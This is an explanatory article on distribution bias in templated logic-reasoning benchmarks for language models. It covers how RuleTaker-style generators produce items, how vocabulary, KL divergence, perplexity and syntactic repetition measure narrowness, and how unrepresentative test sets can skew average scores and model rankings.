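# Distribution bias in templated logic benchmarks for language models

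## How templated logic benchmarks are made and where bias can enter

A templated logic benchmark is a set of computer-generated questions that researchers use to measure how well a language model reasons. Each question gives some facts and rules and a statement, and the model has to judge whether the statement follows from them. The model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. To make each question, a program generates a small logical problem, derives the answer formally, and puts the problem into English by inserting words from a list into a few fixed sentence patterns, called templates. The best-known benchmarks date from 2020 to 2023, and researchers still compare new ones against them.

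Distribution bias is a mismatch between the distribution of items in a test set and the distribution over which its users want the score to hold. People who quote a score on a templated logic benchmark usually want to know how well the model handles premises in general, as people actually write them. The test set, however, contains sentences like "If someone is quiet and smart then they are furry."

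### Entailment, labels and the two forms of a problem

The right answer to an item depends on entailment. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. "All cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" together entail "Fae is a carnivore", and a reader can see this without knowing anything about cats or Fae. Entailment does not require the premises to be true. *Towards LogiGLUE* (Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of logical reasoning datasets, distinguishes a valid conclusion, which the premises fully support, from a sound one, which also rests on true premises. Most machine-made problems test only validity.

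The correct answer to an item is its label. Many sets have three. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, define them for premises P and a conclusion C, writing ⊨ for "entails" and ¬ for "not":

- True, if P ⊨ C
- False, if P ⊨ ¬C
- Unknown, if P entails neither C nor ¬C

Some datasets call the third label Uncertain or Neutral. Others omit it and adopt a closed-world assumption, under which any statement that has no proof counts as false. This can produce odd results. In an example from *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), a reasoner that knows only "If my car does not have gas then it is not working" concludes that the car is not working because it cannot prove that the car has gas. A label therefore depends on the dataset's convention as well as on the premises.

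Every item also has a logical form and a surface form. The logical form is the structure of the premises and the statement to be judged, apart from their wording. The surface form is the wording and sentence order. *RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) includes the rule "If Charlie is tall or smart, then Gary is kind." Its logical form is F(a) ∨ G(a) → H(b), where a and b are individuals, F, G and H are properties, ∨ means "or" and the arrow means "if … then". "Gary is kind if Charlie is tall or smart" has the same logical form but a different surface form, and so does "If the pump is old or rusty, then the valve is loose." "If Gary is not kind, then Charlie is neither tall nor smart" has a different logical form, even though it is logically equivalent to the original rule.

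### From symbols to English in four steps

In 2020, Clark and colleagues built a generator that produced the dataset now known as RuleTaker. The generator is a good example to trace because several later teams started from it.

1. The program samples facts and rules. It draws a few names from a pool of eight (Anne, Bob and so on up to Harry) and a few adjectives from a pool of fourteen, among them "red", "kind" and "furry". From these it assembles up to sixteen facts and at most nine rules, each rule with one or two conditions and a conclusion. About four rules in five are general rules about "someone"; the rest concern a particular individual. A second type of problem uses animals in place of people and adds relations such as "chases" and "needs".

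2. A prover, a program that decides by formal rules whether a conclusion follows from premises, computes the labels. It applies the rules to the facts, adds whatever they yield to the stock of facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Problems that contain a contradiction go in the bin, as do problems whose longest chain of inference is shorter than the designers wanted. The program then picks statements to ask about. Conclusions the prover has reached get the label True, and negated conclusions get False. Statements without a proof are false under the closed-world assumption, but the program turns half of them round ("not f" in place of "f") and labels those True. The set ends up with equal numbers of True and False answers.

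3. The program chooses a template for each sentence. RuleTaker has three for rules: "If … then …", "All … people are …", and the same again without "All". *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) prints some of these patterns with their slots showing, for instance "If the c is (not) X then the c is (not) Y", where c stands for a thing and X and Y for adjectives.

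4. Words from the list go into the slots. In RuleTaker this step is almost a formality, since the program has written its facts with English words from the start: internally, "Bob is big" is the string ("Bob" "is" "big" "+"). The order makes no difference to the label. To the prover "big" and "green" are bare symbols, and any other two words would do as well.

The prover's result does not depend on vocabulary, so a generator can express one logical form in any number of ways. The table below translates a small RuleTaker-style item from symbols into English, then shows the same templates filled with different nouns and adjectives. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∀x means "for every x".

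| Part | Logical form | RuleTaker-style English | Same templates, other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | F(a) | Erin is quiet. | Marta is solvent. |
| Fact | G(a) | Erin is smart. | Marta is insured. |
| Fact | F(b) | Gary is quiet. | Piotr is solvent. |
| Rule | ∀x (F(x) ∧ G(x) → H(x)) | If someone is quiet and smart then they are furry. | If someone is solvent and insured then they are creditworthy. |
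| Rule | ∀x (H(x) → K(x)) | Furry people are cold. | Creditworthy people are eligible. |
| Statement | K(a) | Erin is cold. | Marta is eligible. |
| Label | True | True | True |

The proof has two steps. Erin is quiet and smart, so the first rule makes her furry, and the second rule then makes her cold. If the statement were "Gary is cold", the prover would find no proof, because no premise establishes whether Gary is smart. The label would then be Unknown, or False under the closed-world assumption.

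The two English versions form a reworded pair, meaning two items with the same logical form and label but different words. A perfect reasoner would answer both the same way, but a language model may not, because the version about Marta resembles text from a bank and the version about Erin resembles very little that anyone writes. Both versions use the same sentence patterns in the same order, so a longer word list alone gives a generator more vocabulary but no new ways to phrase a rule.

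### The main templated datasets

RuleTaker covers only rules that join their conditions with "and", with or without negation, and conclusions up to five steps away. It tests whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can learn to imitate a prover, and it has 100,000 questions for each of five depth limits. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) keeps the templated English and adds proofs to the answers. It also includes a second version under an open-world assumption, where a statement that can be neither proved nor refuted is labelled Unknown.

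LogicNLI (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*) covers seven logical operators: "and", "or", "not", "if … then", "is equivalent to", "all" and "some". A program draws names and adjectives from lists and turns each formula into a sentence by rule. People then correct the grammar, remove ambiguities and vary the wording slightly. LogicNLI has a fourth label, Paradox, for cases where the premises imply both a statement and its negation.

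In 2022 Sanyal and colleagues built RobustLR to test whether models detect small changes in the logic. Its rules combine "and", "or" and "not", and its templates express adjectives and family relations, as in "The {X} of {b} is {a}". Starting from "Charlie is tall" and "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall", the generator can add "and round" to the rule's condition, which changes "Erin is kind" from True to Unknown. The generator does not match names to genders, so it can describe Bob as Gary's daughter.

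PrOntoQA, from the same year, has the simplest logic of the group. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generate a chain of three to ten concepts, each a subtype of the next, and ask about something a few links up the chain. A model only needs to repeat the inference from the example about Fae. They produce the sentences with a small grammar ("Every cat is a carnivore", "All cats are carnivores"), often using invented nouns such as "wumpus". PrOntoQA's 2023 successor, PrOntoQA-OOD, also uses templates but, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, covers six deduction rules and varies the width of a problem as well as its depth.

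All these teams used stiff English mainly because it keeps the labels certain. A template always expresses the same formula in the same way, whereas a person or a language model writing freely can change the logic by accident. Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which templates preserve logical correctness but limit variety, while manual and model-written text is richer but harder to keep consistent with the logic behind it. Saparov and He also took advantage of their grammar being simple enough for a program to translate a model's written reasoning back into logic and check each step.

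Templates also let a designer set the difficulty. If the generator can produce proofs of exactly one, three or five steps with everything else unchanged, a drop in accuracy is easier to attribute to length. A generator can also produce a practically unlimited number of items. FOLIO, a logic dataset written by hand, has 227 test items, and a generator can produce that many in moments. Templating has spread beyond specialist logic tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a general suite, includes deduction problems that a program generates on the fly from a template and a list of subjects and attributes.

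The remaining reason concerns world knowledge. A model that has read a lot about cats may know that they are animals without following any chain of premises. Random pairings of adjectives give it little such help, and invented nouns give it less. The concern was justified for models of the time. When Saparov and He tested InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, it did much better on rules that agreed with the real world, and its accuracy on those rules did not drop when proofs grew from three steps to five. Its accuracy on five-step proofs fell to chance when the nouns were invented and the sentences came in the harder order.

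Designers picked these words because they give a model no information, which makes the benchmark a purer test of logic. But text made of such words is unusual, so the choice also moves the benchmark's language further from the language in which people mostly reason.

### Two ways for bias to enter

Bias can get into a templated benchmark in two quite different ways, and the word "bias" is in use for both.

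One kind of bias is poor coverage, where the items represent little of the language that the score is supposed to cover. A generator with three rule templates and fourteen adjectives can produce 100,000 items that never use "unless", "provided that" or "except where", and producing another 100,000 would not help. This kind of bias enters mostly at the third and fourth steps of the pipeline, with the templates and the word list.

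Bias can also enter at the first step, since a generator may leave out whole types of logical problem. Clark and colleagues found this when they trained models on generated problems and tested them on small, handwritten rule sets about electrical circuits. On the largest rule set, the model trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7%, while a model trained on problems no deeper than one step scored 97.5%. Almost all the failures of the models trained on deeper problems involved questions about the conclusion of a rule whose conditions the facts did not satisfy. The generator very rarely produced closely related questions.

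Bias can also enter through an artifact, a surface or statistical feature of the items that predicts the label without any reasoning. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses an artifact to answer. Some artifacts are in the wording. Others are statistical features, which are simple counts or averages, such as the number of rules in an item. These can correlate with the label because of how the program samples problems. Any step in making the benchmark can introduce artifacts. An artifact can let a model score well for the wrong reason, even if the test uses exactly the language that the test's users care about.

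PrOntoQA shows that a benchmark's language can stay narrow after an artifact is removed. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT could use a shortcut to predict the labels in an early version almost perfectly. If the question was whether Sally, a cat, is a vertebrate, the problem always contained exactly one sentence of the form "Every … is (not) a vertebrate". The model could find that sentence, ignore the concept in the blank, and answer False if the sentence contained "not" and True otherwise. The fix was to insert, at a random position, a sentence about an unrelated concept, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate." The passage then contains the phrase both with and without "not", so the model has to work out which sentence applies to Sally. This removes that shortcut, though not necessarily others. The language hardly changed, because the repaired problems come from the same small grammar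 and are only one sentence longer.

Artifacts can also occur in datasets with varied language. Suppose a test set has premises from thousands of newspaper articles and statements written by paid annotators. The vocabulary is large and the sentences share no pattern, but the annotators, working quickly, make most of their false statements by adding "never" to true ones. A model could then do well by answering False whenever it sees "never", without reading the article. Luo and colleagues note that crowdsourced datasets offer diverse linguistic structures but often contain biases that inflate accuracy scores.

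So fixing one problem may not fix the other. Replacing "furry" with "creditworthy" throughout a dataset doesn't change the number of rules in each item, so any correlation between that number and the label remains. Balancing the labels doesn't add vocabulary. The two problems do compound each other in one respect. When every rule about vertebrates uses the same few words in the same order, a model can exploit a clue by matching a single string, whereas in more varied prose it would first have to recognise the clue in many different wordings.

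The literature uses "bias" for both problems. Tian and colleagues added the Paradox label to avoid "spurious correlations caused by dataset bias", by which they mean artifacts. In *DivLogicEval*, a benchmark that puts more varied sentences into its logical problems, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "distribution bias" to mean that a test set represents natural language poorly. They apply the statistical principle that test items should be independent random draws from the distribution of interest, and object that the predefined templates of RuleTaker, LogicNLI and PrOntoQA violate it. They make the same complaint about FOLIO, whose items come from a particular domain and may reflect its annotators' preferences, and they concede that their own benchmark has some bias of this kind too. Their objection would stand even if no item gave its answer away. Since nobody knows the exact distribution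 of an ideal logic test, they use Wikipedia as a stand-in for general text and compare word frequencies.

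## Measuring how narrow the language is

Chung and colleagues measured distribution bias by counting the distinct words in each test set and calculating how far the frequencies of those words are from word frequencies in Wikipedia. They compared several templated datasets, the handwritten FOLIO, their own DivLogicEval, and two collections of exam questions, ReClor and LogiQA2. The exam questions come from graduate admission tests and the Chinese civil service exam, and are included only as a reference because they require common sense as well as logic.

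| Benchmark | Items in test set | Distinct words | KL divergence from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustLR | 120,000 | 47 | 6.28 |
| RuleTaker | 100,000 | 67 | 4.29 |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | 1,450 | 108 | 6.24 |
| LogicNLI | 2,000 | 241 | 4.62 |
| FOLIO | 227 | 1,140 | 2.77 |
| DivLogicEval | 900 | 6,748 | 1.87 |
| ReClor | 1,000 | 7,785 | 1.44 |
| LogiQA2 | 1,470 | 13,546 | 1.32 |

RobustLR's test set has 120,000 items but only 47 different words, while FOLIO's has 227 items and 24 times as many different words. These counts don't show how often each word occurs. A large test set could contain 10,000 different words but use 9,900 of them only once each, so the other 100 would make up nearly all of the text.

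### KL divergence from Wikipedia

KL divergence takes frequency into account. For two distributions P and Q over the same words, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

where the sum runs over every word w. Each word contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two frequencies, weighted by its frequency in P. The total is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

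Take a language with four words. In the reference text their frequencies are R = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). In the test set they are T = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), so the fourth word never appears. Then

D(T‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0 ≈ 0.157 nats

The missing word adds nothing to D(T‖R), because its weight in T is zero. In D(R‖T), its term is 0.1 ln(0.1/0), which is infinite, so the total is infinite too. D(T‖R) is large when the test set often uses words that are rare in the reference. D(R‖T) is closer to what people mean by poor coverage, because it is large when the test set leaves out words that are common in the reference.

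The usual way to avoid infinite values is smoothing, which gives every unseen word a small share of the frequency. The size of that share affects the divergence even when the texts stay the same. If the fourth word gets 0.001 and the other shares shrink to keep the total at 1, D(R‖T) is 0.424 nats. If it gets 0.0001, D(R‖T) is 0.654 nats.

Chung and colleagues don't state the direction of their KL divergence, the base of the logarithm, or any smoothing. RuleTaker's test set has only 67 distinct words and omits most of the words in any sample of Wikipedia, so the divergence of Wikipedia from RuleTaker would be infinite without some adjustment. The opposite direction would probably be infinite for PrOntoQA-OOD, which contains invented nouns such as "lempus" that Wikipedia presumably lacks. Since all eight published figures are finite, Chung and colleagues must have smoothed the frequencies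 or dropped some words, and another team could not reproduce the exact values without knowing how.

For this reason, small differences in the table, such as 4.29 against 4.62, mean little. The gap between the four datasets with short word lists, which all score above 4, and the rest, which all score below 3, is more reliable. If the figures are in nats, a score of 4.29 means that a word in one of the two texts is, on geometric average, about 73 times as frequent there as in the other. For LogiQA2, the factor is just under 4.

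The two measures rank the datasets differently. RuleTaker has fewer words than PrOntoQA-OOD but is much closer to Wikipedia by KL divergence. A likely reason is that RuleTaker's few words are ordinary English, while many of PrOntoQA-OOD's are made up. Unlike a word count, KL divergence reflects whether people use the words.

The related Jensen–Shannon divergence would avoid some of the trouble. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and then averages the results, so it is the same in both directions and never infinite. In the four-word example it is 0.050 nats. But Altmann, Dias and Gerlach (2016), in *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts*, show that words in a particular range of frequencies dominate divergences of this kind, because a few words in any text are very common and most are very rare. Two test sets can therefore be equally far from Wikipedia for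 different reasons. Since the total is a sum over words, publishing the words that contribute most to it would take little effort and make the figure easier to interpret.

### Sample size and the definition of a word

The table above lists 1,140 words for FOLIO, while the paper that introduced the dataset, *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), gives 4,351. The counts are compatible because Chung and colleagues used only the 227 test items, while Schoelkopf and colleagues used all 1,435 items.

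Vocabulary grows with the amount of text, roughly following Heaps' law, V(n) = K·n^β. Here V(n) is the number of distinct words in a text of n words, and K and β are constants fitted to the data. For natural language β is usually below 1, so the growth slows but continues. If we use the number of items in place of the number of words, a β of about 0.73 accounts for the whole gap between FOLIO's two counts. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fitted the law to answers by people and by language models and found that vocabulary grew much faster in the human answers.

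A templated benchmark's vocabulary should stop growing once the generator has used every word on its list. A comparison at unequal sizes is therefore unfair to FOLIO but not to RuleTaker. A generator that draws on a very large store of sentences, however, has no natural vocabulary size, because a longer run would produce more distinct words.

Other disagreements are harder to explain by sample size. Schoelkopf and colleagues count 1,077 distinct words in LogicNLI, while Chung and colleagues count 241. The full dataset has ten times as many items as the test set, but a dataset built mostly from word lists should stop adding new words long before it reaches that size. Neither paper explains the difference.

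The vocabulary count may depend partly on how a word is defined. Chung and colleagues split text into units for counting with the tokenizer from NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. Consider the text "All cats are carnivores. Every cat is a carnivore." It has ten distinct words if punctuation counts and each spelling is a separate word. It has six if punctuation is left out and singular and plural forms count as the same word. For a dataset with a vocabulary in the tens, choices like these could change the count by a large fraction.

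The type–token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, falls as a text gets longer because common words keep recurring. It can therefore make the vocabulary of a longer text look poorer than it is. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) reports type–token ratios of 0.81 to 0.96 for a Gemini model and 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o Mini in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Gemini's vocabulary looks richer by this measure, but GPT-4o Mini gave longer answers and produced about three and a half times as many distinct words overall.

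The remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) drew ten random samples of 20,000 words from each collection and averaged the ratios. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) cut its own dataset to the size of the competing benchmark and repeated the measurement on 100 random subsets to estimate the error. Either procedure would suit logic benchmarks. Chung and colleagues cut the Wikipedia sample to about the length of FOLIO's test set but left the test sets at sizes from 227 to 120,000 items.

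That cut also introduces error. FOLIO has about five premises per story and ten words per sentence, which would make the Wikipedia sample roughly 13,000 words long. A sample that short omits many of the words in Wikipedia, and two such samples would differ from each other. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the resulting error for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The derivation implies that the entropy of a text, from which the divergence is calculated, comes out too low by about V/(2N) nats, where V is the number of distinct words and N is the length of the sample. With 3,000 distinct words in 13,000, that would be about 0.12 nats. The error in a KL divergence may well be different, but it has the same cause. The KL divergence between two Wikipedia samples of this length would be a useful floor for the other figures, but Chung and colleagues do not report it.

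### Wikipedia as the target

The reference text was a subset of Simple English Wikipedia, which asks its contributors to use basic words and short sentences. It is a reasonable, if rough, stand-in for general text, and is enough to show that a 47-word vocabulary is unusual.

Wikipedia is less convincing as a target to match closely, because a logic test needs many more conditionals and negations than an encyclopedia does. Suppose that "if" makes up 5% of the words in a test set and 0.2% of those in Wikipedia. That word alone adds 0.05 × ln 25, or about 0.16 nats, to the test set's divergence from Wikipedia, and a test designer would not want to remove that difference.

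The right reference text depends on how people will use the score. Someone choosing a model to check insurance contracts would do better to compare the test with insurance contracts, which are full of words like "unless" and "notwithstanding" and are little like an encyclopedia in simple English. None of these distances shows by itself how wrong a model's score is.

### Reading grade and perplexity

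Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a different comparison in *JustLogic*, a benchmark whose generator puts real sentences from a large collection into machine-made arguments. They report vocabulary and the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs to understand a text. The one unfamiliar dataset in their comparison, CLUTRR, consists of short stories about family relationships.

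| Benchmark | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 0.96 | 101 |
| CLUTRR | 6.67 | 1,396 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 17.10 | 10,004 |
| FOLIO | 18.75 | 4,351 |
| JustLogic | 20.55 | 10,557 |

The figures for ProofWriter and FOLIO match those of Schoelkopf and colleagues, so they may not be independent counts. The figure for LogiQA 2.0 is lower than the 13,546 that Chung and colleagues found in its test set alone. A whole dataset cannot have fewer words than a part of it, so the two teams must have counted by different rules or used different portions or versions.

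On both measures JustLogic looks like human writing and ProofWriter like a first reader for small children. But the grade depends on only two things, the average number of words per sentence and of syllables per word:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"If the pump is old, the valve is loose" scores −0.3. Putting the same two statements into one of JustLogic's conditional templates, "Once we know that x, we also know that y," raises the score to 3.2. The logic is the same and the vocabulary is no harder, but the sentence is seven words longer. A wordy template can therefore raise the score of every item in a dataset while adding only one pattern.

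Chen and colleagues advise using scores above 12 only for relative comparison, but even the relative order is doubtful. When they compare sample texts, they judge LogiQA 2.0 to be linguistically more complex than JustLogic, although LogiQA 2.0's grade is more than three points lower.

They also worried about the opposite problem, that JustLogic's language might be so unnatural that it confuses models for reasons unrelated to logic. To test this they measured perplexity. A language model reads a text word by word (strictly, in tokens, which are often parts of words) and gives a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted the words that actually came:

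perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model assigned to each word given the words before it. If a three-word text gets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Chen and colleagues measured perplexity with two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. JustLogic's perplexity was about the same as FOLIO's and lower than that of ProofWriter, CLUTRR and LogiQA 2.0, so the models predicted JustLogic's long sentences better than ProofWriter's short, plain ones.

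Chen and colleagues attribute the result to ProofWriter's "unnatural symbolic-like language", and the way its generator works suggests why such language is hard to predict. After "The dog needs the", the program picks the next noun at random from a short list, so knowing about dogs doesn't help a model guess it. JustLogic's generator makes one random choice per statement and the rest is ordinary English, so after "every soul is a candidate for", the word "immortality" is a fair guess. JustLogic also repeats whole statements, because a premise has to connect with another premise, and a model can easily predict a statement it has just read.

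The test suggests that JustLogic's wording is not especially foreign to models, but it does not establish that the wording is close to what people write. Schaffelder and Gatt measured perplexity on answers that people and several models gave to the same general questions. For the smaller of their two Llama models, median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers by other models of similar size, and 7.04 on answers by people. The larger model's medians followed the same order. Human writing was the least predictable, so a dataset could get a lower perplexity by becoming less like human writing.

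Perplexity also fails to track variety. ProofWriter has a narrow vocabulary but high perplexity, because it picks words from its list at random. Repeated phrasing lowers perplexity, because familiar sentence frames are easy to predict. A benchmark with both features can therefore have high or low perplexity.

### Repeated sentence patterns

Word frequencies contain no information about word order. "All cats are carnivores" and "All carnivores are cats" have the same word counts, and shuffling the words within every sentence of a test set would leave its vocabulary and KL divergence unchanged. This is a serious gap for a templated benchmark, because templates are sentence patterns.

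Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, developed measures of repeated grammatical patterns. They were studying repetitive writing by language models, but the method applies to any collection of texts. A program labels each word with its part of speech, then searches for sequences of labels that recur. The sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a". Shaib and colleagues call a recurring sequence of four to eight labels a syntactic template.

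The reworded pair about Erin and Marta shows how this applies to logic benchmarks. The two versions differ in every name and adjective, but their part-of-speech sequences are identical, barring errors by the labelling program.

One way to measure this repetition is to compress the sequence of part-of-speech labels, as Shaib and colleagues do. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, and a higher ratio means more repetition. When OLMo-7B, an open language model, wrote freely with ordinary random sampling, the ratio for its labels was 5.81. In an extreme case, the model had no prompt and always chose the most likely next word, which should make it write the same text every time, and the ratio was 702.8.

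Shaib and colleagues also report the share of texts that contain at least one frequent template, but this measure would be nearly useless here. The share was already about 97% for OLMo-7B's summaries of film reviews, and it would be 100% by construction in a benchmark made from three rule patterns. The number of templates per word, which they also report, can vary more.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which Shaib also worked on, compares nine diversity scores on news summaries. The compression ratio of the part-of-speech labels separated human from model writing more often than any other score. The compression ratio of the words themselves was fast to compute and agreed closely with most of the slower scores. On journalists' own summaries, the ratio was 2.28 for words and 5.33 for labels. On Unnatural Instructions, a collection of tasks that a language model wrote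 with almost no human labour, the ratios were 4.19 and 7.28. A templated logic benchmark would very probably score higher still, because it has a smaller vocabulary and fewer patterns.

Another common score is self-BLEU, which is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in a reference text. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines self-BLEU as the average of each text's BLEU score, with all the other texts in the collection as references. A high value means that the texts share many phrases. In RuleTaker, almost any four-word sequence from one item, such as "If someone is quiet", must occur in many of the other 99,999 items, so the score would be close to its maximum of 1.

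Self-BLEU has two practical problems. First, its scores are hard to compare across datasets and implementations. The score rises with the number of references, which favours small datasets, and some implementations compare texts in pairs instead, which gives much lower values. Schaffelder and Gatt's figures correspond to a self-BLEU of about 0.11 for human answers, while *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports scores between 0 and 0.05 for all its news texts. Second, self-BLEU is slow to compute. Estimated times for it and similar scores on about 50,000 instructions ranged from 48 to 800 hours, so anyone applying it to RuleTaker would need to take a sample.

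All these scores also depend on text length. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a method for adding knowledge to models, controls for this by cutting every text to exactly 100 words before computing compression ratios and self-BLEU. That works for comparing whole collections of prose, but in a logic benchmark it could cut off the later premises, so it would be better to sample complete items up to a fixed total length.

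The two obvious ways of making a templated benchmark more varied affect the measures differently. The table gives the changes expected from the definitions, assuming the new words are ordinary English and the number of items stays the same.

| Measure | Longer word list, same templates | More templates, same word list |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | Rises | Hardly changes |
| KL divergence from Wikipedia | Usually falls | Hardly changes |
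| Compression ratio of the words | Falls | Falls |
| Self-BLEU | Falls | Falls |
| Compression ratio of part-of-speech labels | Hardly changes | Falls |

A designer could replace fourteen adjectives with five thousand, keep the same templates, and appear to have solved the problem by reporting only the first two rows. Including the last row would show that the templates had not changed.

Variety in a dataset's English patterns is also distinct from variety in its logic. Schoelkopf and colleagues count 48 different sentence-level logical structures in RuleTaker, 30 in LogicNLI and 76 in FOLIO. FOLIO has about one and a half times as many structures as RuleTaker, but by their count its vocabulary is 43 times as large.

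Even a dataset with many words and many patterns can be repetitive within each item. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, note that logic benchmarks, including handwritten ones, tend to use the same expression each time a concept recurs, where a person might write "student" in one sentence and "the pupil" in the next. In a sample item from JustLogic, the clause "every soul is a candidate for immortality" appears word for word in two premises, so a model can connect them by matching strings, without recognising that two phrasings mean the same thing. JustLogic's vocabulary count of 10,557 words doesn't reveal this repetition because the variety comes from differences between items. Li and colleagues find the repetition by listing expressions that occur at least twice in a single problem, and they use the list to decide what to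 reword. The share of recurring concepts that keep exactly the same wording would also serve as a measure of narrowness.

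## What a narrow sample does to an average score

Chung and colleagues cite two textbooks on survey sampling, Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977) and Lohr's *Sampling: Design and Analysis* (2021), for the principle of independent random draws. They write that the result of a test that violates this principle "will be biased and unreliable", but in their introduction they write only that such a test "may" give a biased result. The weaker claim is correct, because unrepresentative items bias a score only if the model's accuracy also varies with the features that are over- or underrepresented in the sample.

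### Bias as a mismatch of weights

Suppose there are several ways to phrase the same logical problems, numbered k = 1, 2 and so on. Let aₖ be a model's accuracy on problems phrased in way k, tₖ the share of test items with that phrasing, and gₖ its share in the target, meaning the language over which the test's users want the score to hold. The test score and the value it ought to estimate are both weighted means of the same accuracies:

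test score = Σ tₖaₖ

target value = Σ gₖaₖ

bias = Σ (tₖ − gₖ)aₖ

Suppose a model answers 95% of items correctly when the rules read "If … then …" and 75% under every other phrasing. The test uses only "If … then …" rules, which make up 40% of the target distribution. The model scores 95% on the test, but its accuracy on the target distribution is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 75 = 83%, so the test overstates its ability by 12 points. More items of the same kind would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not reduce the 12-point error.

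If the accuracies are swapped, so that the model scores 75% on "If … then …" and 95% on everything else, the test score is 75% and the target value is 87%. A test with narrow language can therefore understate ability as easily as overstate it, and we can't tell which has happened from the test data. Both errors are plausible for a templated benchmark, since stock wording may be easy for a model that has seen a lot of it, and sentences about wumpuses may be harder than ordinary prose.

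If the model is equally accurate under every phrasing, the bias is zero. The test weights and the target weights each add up to 1, so their differences add up to 0, and the sum stays 0 when every difference is multiplied by the same accuracy. The bias can also be zero by chance. If accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70% on three phrasings, a test that uses only the second gives an average of 80%, which is also the average for a target split evenly between the first and third, even though the test and target share no phrasing. In practice, accuracy seems to depend on wording, and *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) concludes from paraphrased questions that benchmarks overstate absolute performance.

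The bias also differs from model to model, so it can change a ranking. Suppose a second model scores 88% on "If … then …" and 84% on the rest. It scores lower than the first model on the test (88% against 95%), but its target value is higher (85.6% against 83%).

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) reweighted the questions in four general benchmarks, none of them a templated logic test. In one scheme, they grouped questions that models tended to get right or wrong together and kept one representative per group. In another, they drew the weights at random. Scores changed by as much as 10%, and models moved by as many as five places in a ranking of 14. The models date from 2023 or earlier. Since nobody is trying to measure performance under random weights, these figures show how sensitive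 the scores are to weighting, not how biased they are.

Survey statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the groups it under-represents. This works only if the sample includes some members of each group. A benchmark with no "unless" items provides no measure of accuracy on them, so reweighting can't correct the average score for their absence.

The choice of target also determines what an error bar refers to. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), which introduces the US standards agency's guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. For RuleTaker, the natural wider population is everything its generator could produce, and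 100,000 random items give an unbiased and very precise estimate of performance on that population. Distribution bias arises when someone quotes the same number as a measure of reasoning in English generally.

### Why a large KL value does not establish a large error

The KL divergences from Wikipedia do not measure how wrong the scores are. Chung and colleagues do not calculate the error their figures would imply, and the calculation that follows is not theirs.

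It uses the total variation distance between two sets of weights, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |tₖ − gₖ|

The bias can be no larger than TV multiplied by the gap between the model's best and worst accuracies. In the example above, TV is 0.6 and the gap is 20 points, which gives 12 points, exactly the bias. Pinsker's inequality then connects TV to KL divergence measured in nats:

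TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Accuracies lie between 0 and 100%, so the bias is at most 100 × √(KL/2) points. In the example, the KL divergence of the test from the target is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, so the limit is 68 points, while the true bias is 12. If the model were equally accurate on all phrasings, the bias would be zero, but the divergence and the limit would stay the same.

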